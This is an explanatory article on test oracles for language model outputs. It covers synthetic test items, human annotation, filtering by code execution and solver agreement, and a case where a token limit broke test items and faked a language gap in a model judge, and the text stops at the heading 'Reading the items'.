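# Synthetic Data and Human Annotation as Test Oracles for Language Model Outputs

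## What a test oracle is and why language model outputs lack one

A test oracle is the part of a software test that decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, uses the example of a function called `isLeapYear`, which should return true when a year is a leap year. A test runs the function on an input, such as 1900, and the oracle passes or fails the output. If the function returns true for 1900, it is wrong. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The oracle needs this rule about centuries to catch the error, and it can't get the rule from the program or its output.

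The computer scientist William Howden introduced the term in 1978. In a 1981 survey, which the software tester Michael Bolton quotes on DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, and listed tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal requirements as forms it might take. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field up to 2012, give a more exact definition. For them an oracle D is a partial function. It takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true or false, or for some records no verdict at all. They measure it against the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer:

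- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts really is acceptable.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is acceptable.

Real oracles generally cannot be both sound and complete. For example, an oracle might check that any year the program reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. This check is complete because it never rejects a correct output, but it is unsound because it accepts "true" for 1900, which was not a leap year.

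The oracle problem is the difficulty of reliably judging whether a result is correct without redoing the work by hand. In the early 1980s, Elaine Weyuker described its hardest form, which involves programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Weyuker also saw that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of a cosine function that returns 4.2, which must be wrong because cosines lie between -1 and 1.

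Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications by how they handled the problem. The largest group, 317, judged outputs against a specification of what the program should do. Another 245 used other sources, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program, and 76 looked for obvious faults such as crashes. The remaining 56 addressed cases with no automatic oracle, where a person has to inspect the outputs. Barr and colleagues call this effort the human oracle cost.

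### Why language models make the problem worse

A customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return shoes she bought 40 days ago, and the shop allows returns for 30 days. "No, returns close after 30 days" is a correct answer, and so are countless rewordings of it. An oracle that compares the output with one stored sentence is sound but badly incomplete, because it fails nearly all of these rewordings. A looser check for the phrase "30 days" would also pass the wrong answer "Yes, the 30 days are only a guideline". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps. It calls their correctness "distributional rather than point-valued", because the same request can produce different and equally acceptable responses.

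The chatbot may also answer differently each time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that repeated queries can produce inconsistent outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove the randomness. A test can pass in one run and fail in the next even if the system hasn't changed. Huo and colleagues note that a developer may then be unable to tell whether the failure comes from a real defect, random sampling or the environment.

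Dobslaw and colleagues organise test design for such systems around the software under test, the goal, the oracles and the inputs. The software under test consists of a component (often just a prompt template), the model that runs it and the configuration, such as the temperature. Changing any of these creates a new system to test, which may behave differently on the same input. The goal breaks down into properties a tester can check. For the shop's chatbot, these might be that the answer agrees with the returns policy and that it is polite. Each property needs its own oracle, and the inputs come last.

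The main addition Dobslaw and colleagues make to the older theory is a way to judge repeated runs. An *atomic* oracle judges one output. An *aggregated* oracle runs the same input several times, applies an atomic oracle to each output and combines the verdicts by a rule that depends on the property being tested. Dobslaw and colleagues would fail a system that violates a required data format in any run, but a majority of polite answers could be enough to pass a test of politeness. Even the strict rule can miss a fault if there are too few runs. A system that breaks the format 5% of the time has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing ten independent runs. The three open-source testing tools that Dobslaw and colleagues examined in 2025 all treated repeated runs of the same input as separate results and could not combine them.

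Whether an answer is acceptable also depends on who is asking. Huo and colleagues observe that an acceptable answer for a product manager may not be one for a technical lead. An account of a server failure that leaves out the error logs could suit the manager and be useless to the lead. Bolton makes the general point that any software's output is correct only relative to "some model, theory, or principle". Everyone shares the principle behind `isLeapYear`, so nobody needs to state it, but a chatbot test that leaves out who is asking and what they need may have no single right verdict.

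### Where a verdict gets its authority

Now that language models write tests and grade outputs, oracles that look the same can differ greatly in what justifies their verdicts. Mughal and Bilal therefore separate three questions: what form the oracle takes (for example, an assertion or an expected value), what mechanism computes pass or fail, and what one would cite to defend the verdict. They call the answer to the third question the *source of authority* and distinguish seven sources.

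All 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review use language models to test ordinary software. They excluded work that tests the language model itself, so the right-hand column below extends their scheme by applying it to the outputs of the shop's chatbot. The counts cover software testing only and don't show how often chatbot evaluators rely on each source.

| Source of authority | What backs the verdict on `isLeapYear(1900)` | Studies with this as main source | Counterpart for a chatbot's answer |
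|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | The written calendar rule | 35 | The shop's written returns policy |
| Implementation-derived | What the current code returns, or its existing tests | 17 | The chatbot's present answer, saved as the expected one |
| Model-parametric | What a language model learned in training | 17 | A second model's own sense of what is right |
| Human-elicited | A person's judgement | 7 | A shop employee's judgement |
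| Reference-differential | A separately written leap-year function | 5 | The answer of a separately built system |
| Regression-from-prior-version | The previous release of the function | 2 | The answer of last month's chatbot |
| Implicit-intrinsic | The program did not crash | 0 | The answer is not empty or cut off |

The rows are in order of frequency, not quality. Mughal and Bilal do argue that the source limits how far one can trust a verdict, by which they mean how well one can defend it. They did not measure error rates by source, and they accept that a faulty specification can in practice be worse than a well-tested reference program.

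An oracle derived from the implementation can detect later changes but not existing faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues in which oracles written by language models tended to capture what a program did rather than what its developers intended. If the shop's chatbot wrongly promises 60 days and someone saves that answer as the expected one, the test will keep passing when the chatbot repeats the mistake.

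The reliability of a reference-differential oracle depends on how independent its reference is. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a check in which several accepted programs run the same input and must all return the same output. The paper calls the result "panel agreement, not semantic truth", because accepted programs may still share a hidden defect. Mughal and Bilal consider this kind of oracle weakest when one model wrote all the programs. The same concern applies to asking one chatbot a question five times and taking the most common answer as the truth.

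The scheme mainly helps to clarify the term *model judge*. A model judge, also called LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that scores or labels outputs. Mughal and Bilal insist that the term names a mechanism and not a source, and the 22 studies they counted that used a model judge drew on different sources. Nine relied on the model's own knowledge, eight on a specification, three on criteria from a person, one on the existing implementation and one on a prior version. Suppose two judges both fail the chatbot's answer about the shoes. One had the returns policy in its prompt, so the shop can check the verdict against the policy. The other was told only to decide whether the answer was correct. That instruction is not a specification, because it does not describe what the chatbot should do, so the shop has nothing to check a disputed verdict against.

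### Three uses of synthetic data

Evaluators without an oracle often turn to synthetic data, which is test material that comes from a program or a model rather than from real use. People use the term for three different things, only some of which come with an oracle.

Often only the input is synthetic. The tools that Dobslaw and colleagues examined can ask a separate model to write new prompts, or can alter existing ones by changing the case, punctuation or language. This gives developers more inputs to test but no way to judge the outputs. Earlier research on software testing had the same gap. Barr and colleagues counted nearly four decades of work on generating inputs automatically, and found that none of the advances addressed how to check the outputs.

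The expected output also appears to be harder for language models to write than the input. *Nexus* (2025), which presents a system for generating test oracles, reports a preliminary study in which the small model GPT-4.1-nano wrote complete tests from descriptions of programming tasks. Researchers then traced every incorrect test to its cause by hand. On HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming problems, the expected output was at fault in 88.89% of the incorrect tests and the input in 11.11%. Invalid inputs did not account for much more than a fifth of the errors on any of the seven benchmarks tested. These percentages cover only the incorrect tests, so they do not measure how often the model wrote one, and a stronger model would presumably write fewer.

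Synthetic data can also include the correct answer. A program might pick two prices, write a shopping question around them and store their sum. The sum is correct because of how the program built the question, which anyone can check by reading the code. When a language model writes both the question and the answer, the stored pair looks the same, but the answer depends on the model's knowledge. In Mughal and Bilal's terms, the authority has moved from a specification to the model's parameters. An intermediate option is the metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should change when the input changes in a known way. It can expose an error without a stored answer.

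Synthetic outputs can also test a judge. Researchers pair a correct answer with a deliberately wrong one and see which the judge prefers. The judge is now the system under test, and the oracle is the knowledge of which answer is wrong. Ballı (2026) argues in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* that this knowledge is only as good as the method that made the wrong answer. If a script replaces a number in the correct answer, comparing the two strings confirms the replacement, but if a model writes the wrong answer freely, someone has to read it to find out whether it is usable.

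### Human labels and reference answers

A human label is a person's judgement that an evaluator stores for later use. The person is called an *annotator*, or rater. The stored judgement serves as a *reference answer*, or gold label, which the evaluator compares with an output. Some reference answers don't come from a person, such as the sum in the shopping question.

Human annotators can produce references or labels, which have different uses. An annotator who writes "no, the limit is 30 days" has produced a reference for the question, which can help grade any later answer to it. An annotator who marks a particular chatbot answer as wrong has produced a label for that answer alone. The label can't be used to grade a differently worded answer, but it can be used to test whether a model judge reaches the same verdict on the same text.

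The authority behind a human label is usually human-elicited, but this can be hard to distinguish from a specification. Mughal and Bilal count a lasting, inspectable description of intended behaviour as a specification, whoever wrote it, and call a criterion human-elicited if someone supplies it for a single judgement. A label from an employee who applies the shop's returns policy to an answer is therefore closer to relying on a specification than a label from one who says which of two answers sounds friendlier. Someone who disputes the first label can consult the policy, but someone who disputes the second can only ask that employee or other people.

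Evaluators often ask several annotators and combine their ratings into one *pooled label*, commonly by majority, median or mean. Mughal and Bilal used such labels as an oracle for a language model in their own review. They had Claude Opus 4.8 sort 2,245 publications by whether each might belong in the review. The two authors then labelled 385 of them as include, maybe or exclude, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. They differed on 71. They settled most of these differences by fixed rules and decided the eight direct conflicts by reading the full text. Judged against the resulting consensus, the model had kept 114 of the 115 publications that belonged and 64 that did not. Some wrongly kept publications were expected, because the model had been instructed to keep doubtful cases.

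Those figures treat the consensus as correct. The one publication the model missed was a borderline case that the authors agreed to include only after discussing its full text. If they had excluded it, the model would have missed no relevant publications, but it would still have wrongly kept the same 64.

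## Building synthetic test cases with a known right answer

Evaluators have five main ways to fix the right answer to a test case before any model attempts it. In the strongest, a program computes the answer. In the weakest, a language model supplies it. A short returns policy from the shop with the chatbot can provide an item for each:

> Customers may return shoes within 30 days of delivery. Members have 45 days. The shop deducts £4 from each refund for return postage.

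### Computing the answer with a program

The evaluator first turns the policy into a rule. If *p* is the price, *d* the number of days since delivery and *L* the customer's limit (30 or 45), then:

refund = *p* − 4 if *d* ≤ *L*, and 0 otherwise.

A program picks the values, puts them into a template and stores the correct answer. If it picks a non-member, 22 days and £60, it produces the question "A customer who is not a member returns a £60 pair of shoes 22 days after delivery. How much does the shop refund?" The stored answer is £56.

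The calculated answer is correct as long as the rule matches the policy, which a reviewer can check by reading one line of code instead of thousands of items. Once someone has written the rule and the template, each new item takes little extra work. The program can also generate more items at values where mistakes are likely, such as days 30, 31, 45 and 46.

A mistake in the rule, however, produces a wrong answer for every item it affects. If the programmer writes *d* < *L*, all the non-member items for day 30 will be wrong. The method also can't test qualities that have no formula, such as whether a reply to an angry customer is polite. Questions built from templates also don't sound like the ones customers write. A model can reword them to make them more natural, but if it drops the words "who is not a member", the stored answer no longer follows from the question.

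### Changing a verified item in a known way

Suppose an employee has confirmed that this statement is true: "A customer who is not a member can return shoes 20 days after delivery." Changing 20 to 50 makes it false, and so does changing "can" to "cannot". Either change gives the evaluator a correct statement and a wrong one that differ in a single detail, which is convenient for testing a model judge.

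The guarantee holds only if someone verified the original and the change reversed its truth. The second condition is easy to get wrong. Changing 20 to 25 leaves the statement true, as does replacing "a customer who is not a member" with "a member". The number has to cross the 30-day limit, so whoever writes the script needs to know the policy.

Checking that the script made a change at all requires no model call or human reading. Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and wrote a script to replace the first number in each, but made it silently skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 and raised no false alarms. In another set, where models had written the wrong answers freely, Ballı had to read the answers to discover that a length limit had cut one model's down to a few words. The comparison is still a weak check, since it would also pass the change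 from 20 to 25.

The main work is verifying the originals and writing the edits. Ballı acknowledges that edited text can be unnatural and includes only the kinds of error someone thought to program. A judge that spots every swapped number may still accept an answer that is wrong because it leaves out an exception.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation needs no stored answer. If *f*(*x*) is the output for an input *x*, and *t* is a known change to the input, the relation specifies how *f*(*t*(*x*)) must compare with *f*(*x*). For a return that arrives in time, the shop's policy implies that a £10 higher price means a £10 higher refund:

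*f*(*p* + 10) = *f*(*p*) + 10.

The evaluator asks the chatbot for the total cost of a £60 pair of shoes and then, with everything else unchanged, of a £70 pair. The second total should be £10 higher. If the chatbot answers £56 and £60, at least one answer is wrong, though the relation doesn't show which. If it answers £60 and £70, it passes, even though both answers leave out the £4 for postage. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a true relation is a complete oracle but not a sound one, because it never rejects a pair of correct answers but accepts errors that are consistent with each other.

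This makes relations most useful when working out the answer takes a lot of work or many answers are acceptable. For example, a chatbot's advice on a complicated complaint should not depend on the customer's name. Each check needs at least two outputs, and often several runs of each input, because a language model's answer may change by chance. With free text, someone must also decide whether differently worded replies give the same advice, which brings back part of the oracle problem.

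Relations that always hold are hard to find. "Returning the shoes one day later does not change the refund" is true for most days but false between day 30 and day 31. Language models can help find relations. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, describes a process in which a model derives relations from a program's specification and then turns them into executable code. But a model may also write relations that the software was never required to satisfy.

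*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) shows how often this kind of test can raise a false alarm. A property-based test checks a general rule, such as a metamorphic relation, on many generated inputs. Researchers had two tools write such tests with Claude Opus 5 and examined 30 failures from each. They did not count a failure as a real fault if the test's expectation was wrong or the documentation left the behaviour open. Only 30% of the failures from one tool and 13% from the other revealed real faults. The samples are small, but when an output breaks a model-written relation, it makes sense to check the relation before blaming the output.

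### Writing questions from a source document

Many questions have answers that can't be computed from a formula but can be found in a document. An evaluator can give a model a passage and ask it to write a question, the answer and the sentence that supports the answer. Given a returns policy, the model might write "How long do members have to return shoes?" with the answer "45 days" and the supporting sentence "Members have 45 days."

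The passage supports this answer, and a person can check that in seconds. A script can confirm that the supporting sentence appears in the passage, but not that the sentence answers the question. For example, the question "How long do customers have to return shoes?" with the answer "30 days" would pass the script's check, even though members are also customers and have 45 days.

Each test case takes one model call and a little reading. If the source document is wrong or out of date, the answer will be too. Answers are less reliable when a question combines several facts, because the model has to work out the answer instead of copying it from a single sentence.

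The same approach works for code if the "document" is a set of existing tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) starts from tests that developers wrote for real changes to 140 open-source projects. It keeps a change only if its new tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' new code. A language model then writes the request that a coding agent will receive, so the tests exist before the request and a correct solution has already passed them.

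A request could still leave out something the tests required, so Cuadron and Gupta had two models attempt the requests without seeing the tests. Between them, the models solved 78% of the requests that made it into the benchmark. Two models, including one that had attempted the requests, searched the remaining ones for missing details. Models from three families then had to approve the final wording of every request. The grades still depend on the developers' tests, which can contain errors.

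### Asking a model for both question and answer

A model can also invent a question and solve it. Given the returns policy, it might write, "A member and a non-member each return a £60 pair of shoes 40 days after delivery. How much does the shop refund in total?" Suppose it stores £112 as the answer. The right answer is £56, because the non-member is ten days late. The policy doesn't state the total, so the answer is only as good as the model's reasoning. This method takes the least work and can cover almost any subject, but nothing outside the model guarantees the answer.

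*Nexus* traced the causes of GPT-4.1-nano's incorrect tests in a preliminary study. On six of the seven benchmarks, a wrong expected output explained between 79.71% and 91.43% of the incorrect tests. On the seventh, none of the errors came from the input. The expected output is probably harder to get right because writing it requires solving the problem, whereas a valid input mostly has to follow a format.

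The main experiment in *Nexus* measured how often the expected outputs were wrong. Researchers gave models a description of a function and an input, asked for the expected output, and compared it with what the benchmark's own solution returned. GPT-4.1-nano was right for 72.35% of the inputs on HumanEval but only 31.11% on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. The larger GPT-4.1-mini managed 79.85% and 45.52%. A model-written answer key is therefore least reliable on hard problems, which are the ones an evaluator needs in order to tell strong models apart. (The model that wrote the test may also have an advantage when it takes it.)

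The errors also cluster by problem. Each problem had 20 inputs, and GPT-4.1-mini got every expected output right for 27.44% of the HumanEval problems. If its errors had been spread at random, a success rate of about 80% per input would have produced a perfect set only about 1% of the time (0.7985²⁰ ≈ 0.011). The model evidently misinterpreted some problems, so several tests for the same problem can be wrong together.

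Newer models do better, although none of the studies below repeats the *Nexus* breakdown with a newer model. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026), reviewers found critical flaws in 10.3% of the sampled tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had written for one project, and in 3.7% of those from Opus 4.6 and later. The reviewers rated the whole test, including its setup, not just the expected output.

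Other results are less encouraging. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) tests models on a harder task, writing a test that exposes a known bug. Only 48.4% of GPT-5's tests, 34.6% of DeepSeek's and 30.5% of Claude's were valid, though the invalid ones may not all have had a wrong expected output. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines a codebase written entirely by Claude. The model wrote code on 105 occasions and introduced an error into the tests eight times and into the code itself four times, counting only mistakes that it noticed and corrected before saving its work.

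Newer models also seem to make a different mix of mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini in two test-writing tools. GPT-5-mini failed less often overall and made fewer mechanical errors, such as calling the wrong function, but the rate of misunderstood requirements rose with both tools. This matters because a mechanical error often makes a test crash, while a test based on a misunderstanding runs normally and gives the wrong verdict.

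Even the strongest models can't yet reliably catch such mistakes themselves. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance that the work contained a mistake. When the models reviewed finished code instead, they were right about its correctness 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

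### Filtering items by running code

Since generated answers are often wrong, most pipelines produce more items than they need and discard the doubtful ones. For programming problems, they can check an item by running the proposed solution against the proposed tests.

*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this filter to make new Python problems from old ones. GPT-4o either altered a problem to be easier, harder or about as difficult, or combined several problems into one. For instance, "Find the sum of an array" became a problem in which the array could contain lists nested to any depth. In some versions of the pipeline, a selection step then favoured the candidates least similar to existing problems.

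For each new problem, GPT-4o wrote a solution and a set of tests, and the pipeline ran the tests on the solution. The model received the results of every attempt so far and could revise the solution, the tests or both. This feedback increased the number of passing problems by 20% over five rounds, with little gain after the third. The pipeline left out any problem that still failed.

The filter kept 163 of 997 candidates based on problems from the coding site LeetCode, and 539 of 1,002 based on MBPP, a set of simpler exercises. (The caption in *InfoSynth* gives these as the numbers removed, but they match the pass rates it reports for each dataset only if they are the numbers kept.) Garg and colleagues then read 100 random problems from each of their six datasets and judged 96% to 98% of them fully correct. With samples of that size, a result of 97% is compatible with a true rate from about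 91% to 99%.

The filter worked well, but it shows only that the solution and the tests agree. GPT-4o wrote both, so both may contain the same misreading. A refund function that ignores membership will pass a test that ignores it too. GPT-4o later rewrote the problem descriptions to cover unusual cases in the tests, such as what to return for an empty list. Most models then scored 5% to 15% higher, which suggests that the original descriptions were unclear. But because this step changes the descriptions to match the tests, an odd expected output can become a requirement.

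The filter also biases the datasets towards problems that need only short chains of reasoning, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. They found that GPT-4o often solved a problem correctly but wrote tests with the wrong expected values, especially when the answer was an exact number that took a long calculation. The pipeline discarded these problems even though they might have been good.

An evaluator who already has a trusted program can avoid wrong expected values by using it to compute them, but the inputs can still be invalid. For example, the refund rule above returns £56 for a £60 pair of shoes sent back on day −3, even though shoes can't be returned before they arrive.

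*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* measures how misleading test results can be when a single accepted program supplies the expected outputs. Researchers altered model-written inputs for competitive programming tasks to create more, then used one accepted program to compute the outputs. On the development tasks, the altered inputs seemed to catch 10.58 to 13.38 percentage points more faulty programs than the originals alone. The gain disappeared when the researchers ran the same tests on other accepted programs and removed any on which the programs disagreed. Two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs without seeing the programs' outputs, and jointly judged about 94% invalid and about 4% valid.

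The trusted program also has to be correct. A study cited in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* found that when models wrote tests from faulty code, the tests inherited the faults, and their fault detection rate fell from 25% to about 14%.

### Checking that a question leads back to its source

Questions written from documents usually can't be checked by running code, so evaluators can use round-trip retrieval instead. They search the whole document collection using the generated question alone, and keep the question only if its source passage comes back at or near the top.

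Suppose the shop's collection also includes a page about its membership scheme. "How long do members have?" might lead to the length of the free trial, so the filter would reject it. "How long do members have to return shoes?" should lead back to the returns policy. The filter removes questions that are clear only when read alongside the passage the model used to write them.

The search filter does not check the stored answer. If the model had wrongly stored "54 days", the question would still lead to the right passage. To check the answer, a second model can answer the question from the retrieved passage, and a script can compare the two answers. The filter also favours questions that repeat the passage's wording, because they make the passage easiest to find. "I'm in your loyalty club, is it too late to send my trainers back?" is closer to what a customer would write but more likely to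 fail. Good questions can also fail when two documents contain the same policy and the search returns the one that wasn't used to write the question.

### Agreement between solvers

For items without code or a source document, the usual filter is to have several solvers answer the question without seeing the stored answer, and to keep the item if they agree. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes a similar method for software tests, which is to run several variants of a program and take the most frequent output as the expected one.

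Agreement among solvers is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the solvers make their mistakes independently. Suppose three solvers are each wrong 20% of the time, and each mistake is equally likely to be any of four wrong answers. If the mistakes are independent, all three solvers give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2³ × (1/4)² = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 questions. If the solvers are copies that always make the same mistake, this happens on 20% of questions, 400 times as often.

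Repeated answers from one model are close to the second case whenever the mistake comes from what the model believes and not from random sampling. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two in a study of Fermi estimation, in which models make rough numerical guesses. The error of answer *r* to question *j* can be written as:

error = *c*ⱼ + *ε*ⱼᵣ,

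where *c*ⱼ is the model's average error on that question and *ε*ⱼᵣ is random variation. The random parts of two answers from the same model had almost no correlation (between −0.010 and +0.032), so averaging many answers cancels them out. But every answer contains the same *c*ⱼ, and no amount of repetition removes it.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In the same Fermi study, the average errors of different models on the same questions were correlated at 0.64 to 0.67, by measures that limit the influence of outliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In one of its datasets, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may get worse as solvers improve.

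A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

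A solver that relies on something other than a model's knowledge is a better check than another model's vote. Three copies of a model might all give £112 for the two pairs of shoes, but applying the refund rule gives £56 and exposes the mistake. Solvers may disagree about a good item because some of them find it too hard. An evaluator who deletes every disputed item will end up with an easier test, so it is better to have a person review them.

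## Checking synthetic items before computing any score

The filters described so far look for wrong answers and unclear questions. A pipeline can also fail to produce the intended text, and this can be hard to notice from the scores. Ballı ran into this problem while measuring the biases of model judges in Turkish and English. One wrong setting made a judge look much worse in Turkish, and each statistical check made the result more convincing.

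### A language gap that did not exist

Each item paired a correct answer with a wrong one, and the judge had to pick the correct one. For the Turkish items, a model read the opening of an encyclopedia article and wrote one short answer faithful to it and one that contradicted it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one set and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote another. The English items came from HaluEval, a public benchmark with pairs of correct and invented answers.

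On 500 Turkish items written by DeepSeek, the judge GLM-5.2 had an accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.96 on the English items. Ballı took this to mean that GLM was weaker in Turkish. A pilot with 50 items had given 0.54, and the larger sample narrowed the 95% confidence interval to between 0.60 and 0.68. GLM's developers reported training data that was mostly Chinese and English, which could explain the lower accuracy in Turkish.

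Ballı then had GLM judge the items Gemini had written. GLM's accuracy was 1.00 on those and 0.61 on a comparison set of 200 items from DeepSeek. GLM now seemed to have trouble specifically with DeepSeek's wrong answers, and Ballı treated this as the main result.

Reading the raw items showed that DeepSeek's wrong answers were unusable. Of these, 81.0% were the start of a conversational opener such as "Tabii ki" ("of course"), cut off a few letters into the next word. Another 12.2% repeated the correct answer word for word, so the judge could only guess. The remaining 6.8% were other fragments.

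The same code sent requests to DeepSeek for answers and to the judges for verdicts, and it limited every output to 5 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is enough for a judge to write "A" or "B", but DeepSeek's correct and wrong answers both averaged only 2.1 words, so GLM was often choosing between two fragments. Gemini's answers went through separate code without this limit.

Ballı raised the limit for written answers to 300 tokens and told the models to leave out openers. The share of well-formed wrong answers rose from 0% to 98.8%, and their average length rose to 20 words. GLM's accuracy on a new set of 80 items was 1.00.

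The size of the false effect is less certain than its cause. Ballı's method section defines "selection" as how often a judge makes the same choice when the two answers carry different labels, but the results section uses "selection accuracy" for the figures above. The results also include a separate "factual accuracy" for GLM. Both measures recovered once the items were fixed, but factual accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points, from 0.845 to 0.99, compared with 39 points for selection accuracy.

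### Why the checks on the scores missed the fault

All of Ballı's checks examined the judge's choices and assumed the items were sound. A larger sample reduces random error, but the limit had damaged every DeepSeek item, so using 500 of them only measured the same fault more precisely. Ballı started from the low score, looked for reasons it might be true, and noticed that DeepSeek's Turkish answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. This difference was visible evidence of the fault, but it also seemed to explain how the low score could be real, because very short answers give a judge little evidence and the judge with the weakest Turkish should be affected most.

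Swapping the writers came closest to finding the fault, because it correctly showed that the problem was in DeepSeek's items and not in Turkish. But the swap changed both the model and the code that called it. Sending both models' requests through the same code would have separated their effects. Pooling the judges would have hidden the fault almost completely, since a majority vote of the three scored 0.962 on the broken items.

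Planning the analysis in advance doesn't protect against faulty items either. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) preregistered a set of items to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The items turned out not to test it, and Gringras had to add a different benchmark. The same study ran 60,112 scored evaluations and found that one method of dividing a task among several model calls lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The confidence interval was narrow, but dividing the task had changed the inputs. Of 150 inputs to the dividing step, 75 contained multiple-choice options. After the division, no more than five at any one position in the chain still had them. The models were answering open questions when the evaluator thought they were choosing from a list, so it's worth reading items in the exact form the model receives.

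A well-chosen control on aggregate scores can sometimes reveal this kind of fault, so Ballı's conclusion that such checks can't is a little too strong. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), who trained models to reason in Greek, describe six failures of their own measurements. Each convinced them of something false before a control exposed it. They also repeated one training run with only the random seed changed, and the score moved by 7.7 points, more than any of the effects they were trying to explain. A control helps only if it varies the part that is broken, and the evaluator usually doesn't know which part that is.

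### A real bias that the fault distorted

Ballı also measured whether judges prefer answers formatted in Markdown. The judge saw the same correct answer twice, once plain and once with a bullet point in front, and had to choose the more faithful version. The table gives the share of choices that went to the bulleted version. A judge with no preference would score about 0.5.

| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 or more words, Turkish |
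|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GLM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Gemini preferred plain text at any length. GLM preferred the bullet point, though less strongly for long answers, and DeepSeek switched from plain text to the bullet point. These preferences were real, but Ballı had misread them because of the broken items. The Turkish and English sets both consisted of answers about two words long, and their similar scores had suggested that the preference didn't depend on language. Length may not account for the whole change, because the long answers came from Gemini and the short Turkish ones from DeepSeek.

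An evaluator who finds a fault like this has to measure everything again, because the original scores did not distinguish false results, such as GLM's apparent trouble with Turkish, from real ones, such as its preference for bullet points.

### What a script can check

When a script makes the wrong answer by editing a correct one, comparing the two strings shows whether the edit took place. This caught every skipped edit in Ballı's test with 50 Turkish sentences, but a perfect score was nearly guaranteed because a skipped edit always leaves two identical strings. The same comparison would have caught only the 12.2% of DeepSeek's broken answers that repeated the correct answer. Edited items have a simple check that freely written ones lack, but they can still be unnatural and narrow.

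Some independent evidence suggests that items made by rule contain fewer faults. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports an audit of Korean speech benchmarks in which two bilingual annotators independently checked each item. In KMMAU, all the audited questions that a rule had generated from facts about the speaker were answerable, compared with 90.0% of those written by a language model and 89.7% of those written entirely by hand. The audit covered only 120 KMMAU items, and questions about a speaker's recorded details may be easier to get right.

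Scripts can also catch some faults in freely written text. According to DeepSeek's developer reference, *Chat Completions API*, every response includes a `finish_reason` field, which is set to `length` if the output reached the token limit. Counting the `length` values would probably have exposed Ballı's fault on the first run.

The same count is useful for the outputs being graded. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, found that their token limits had cut off 65% of responses on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 57% on the medical test MedQA. Their model judge usually marked down the unfinished responses, sometimes when the model being graded had already identified the right answer. They recommend setting the limit high enough to cut off fewer than 5% of responses.

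A further check is to see whether something can pick the correct answers without reading the questions. Ballı had trusted HaluEval on its reputation and acknowledged not having audited it. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that its wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3. They gave a simple classifier six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations. It separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.973. (The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

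*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that an even simpler rule, always picking the shortest answer, is right on 95.9% of HaluEval. That is about the same as GLM's English score of 0.96, the baseline for the supposed collapse in Turkish. GLM may have judged faithfulness in English, but its score is no evidence that it could.

Such flaws spread when one benchmark borrows from another. Namjoo and colleagues note that HaluBench took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval. They also tested TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where their classifier was right 68.9% of the time. Removing the pairs that most clearly revealed the answer brought its accuracy close to chance, but left only 476 of the 790 pairs. Not every such pattern is a defect, because the true answer to a question about a misconception often contains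 "no" or "not".

### Reading the items

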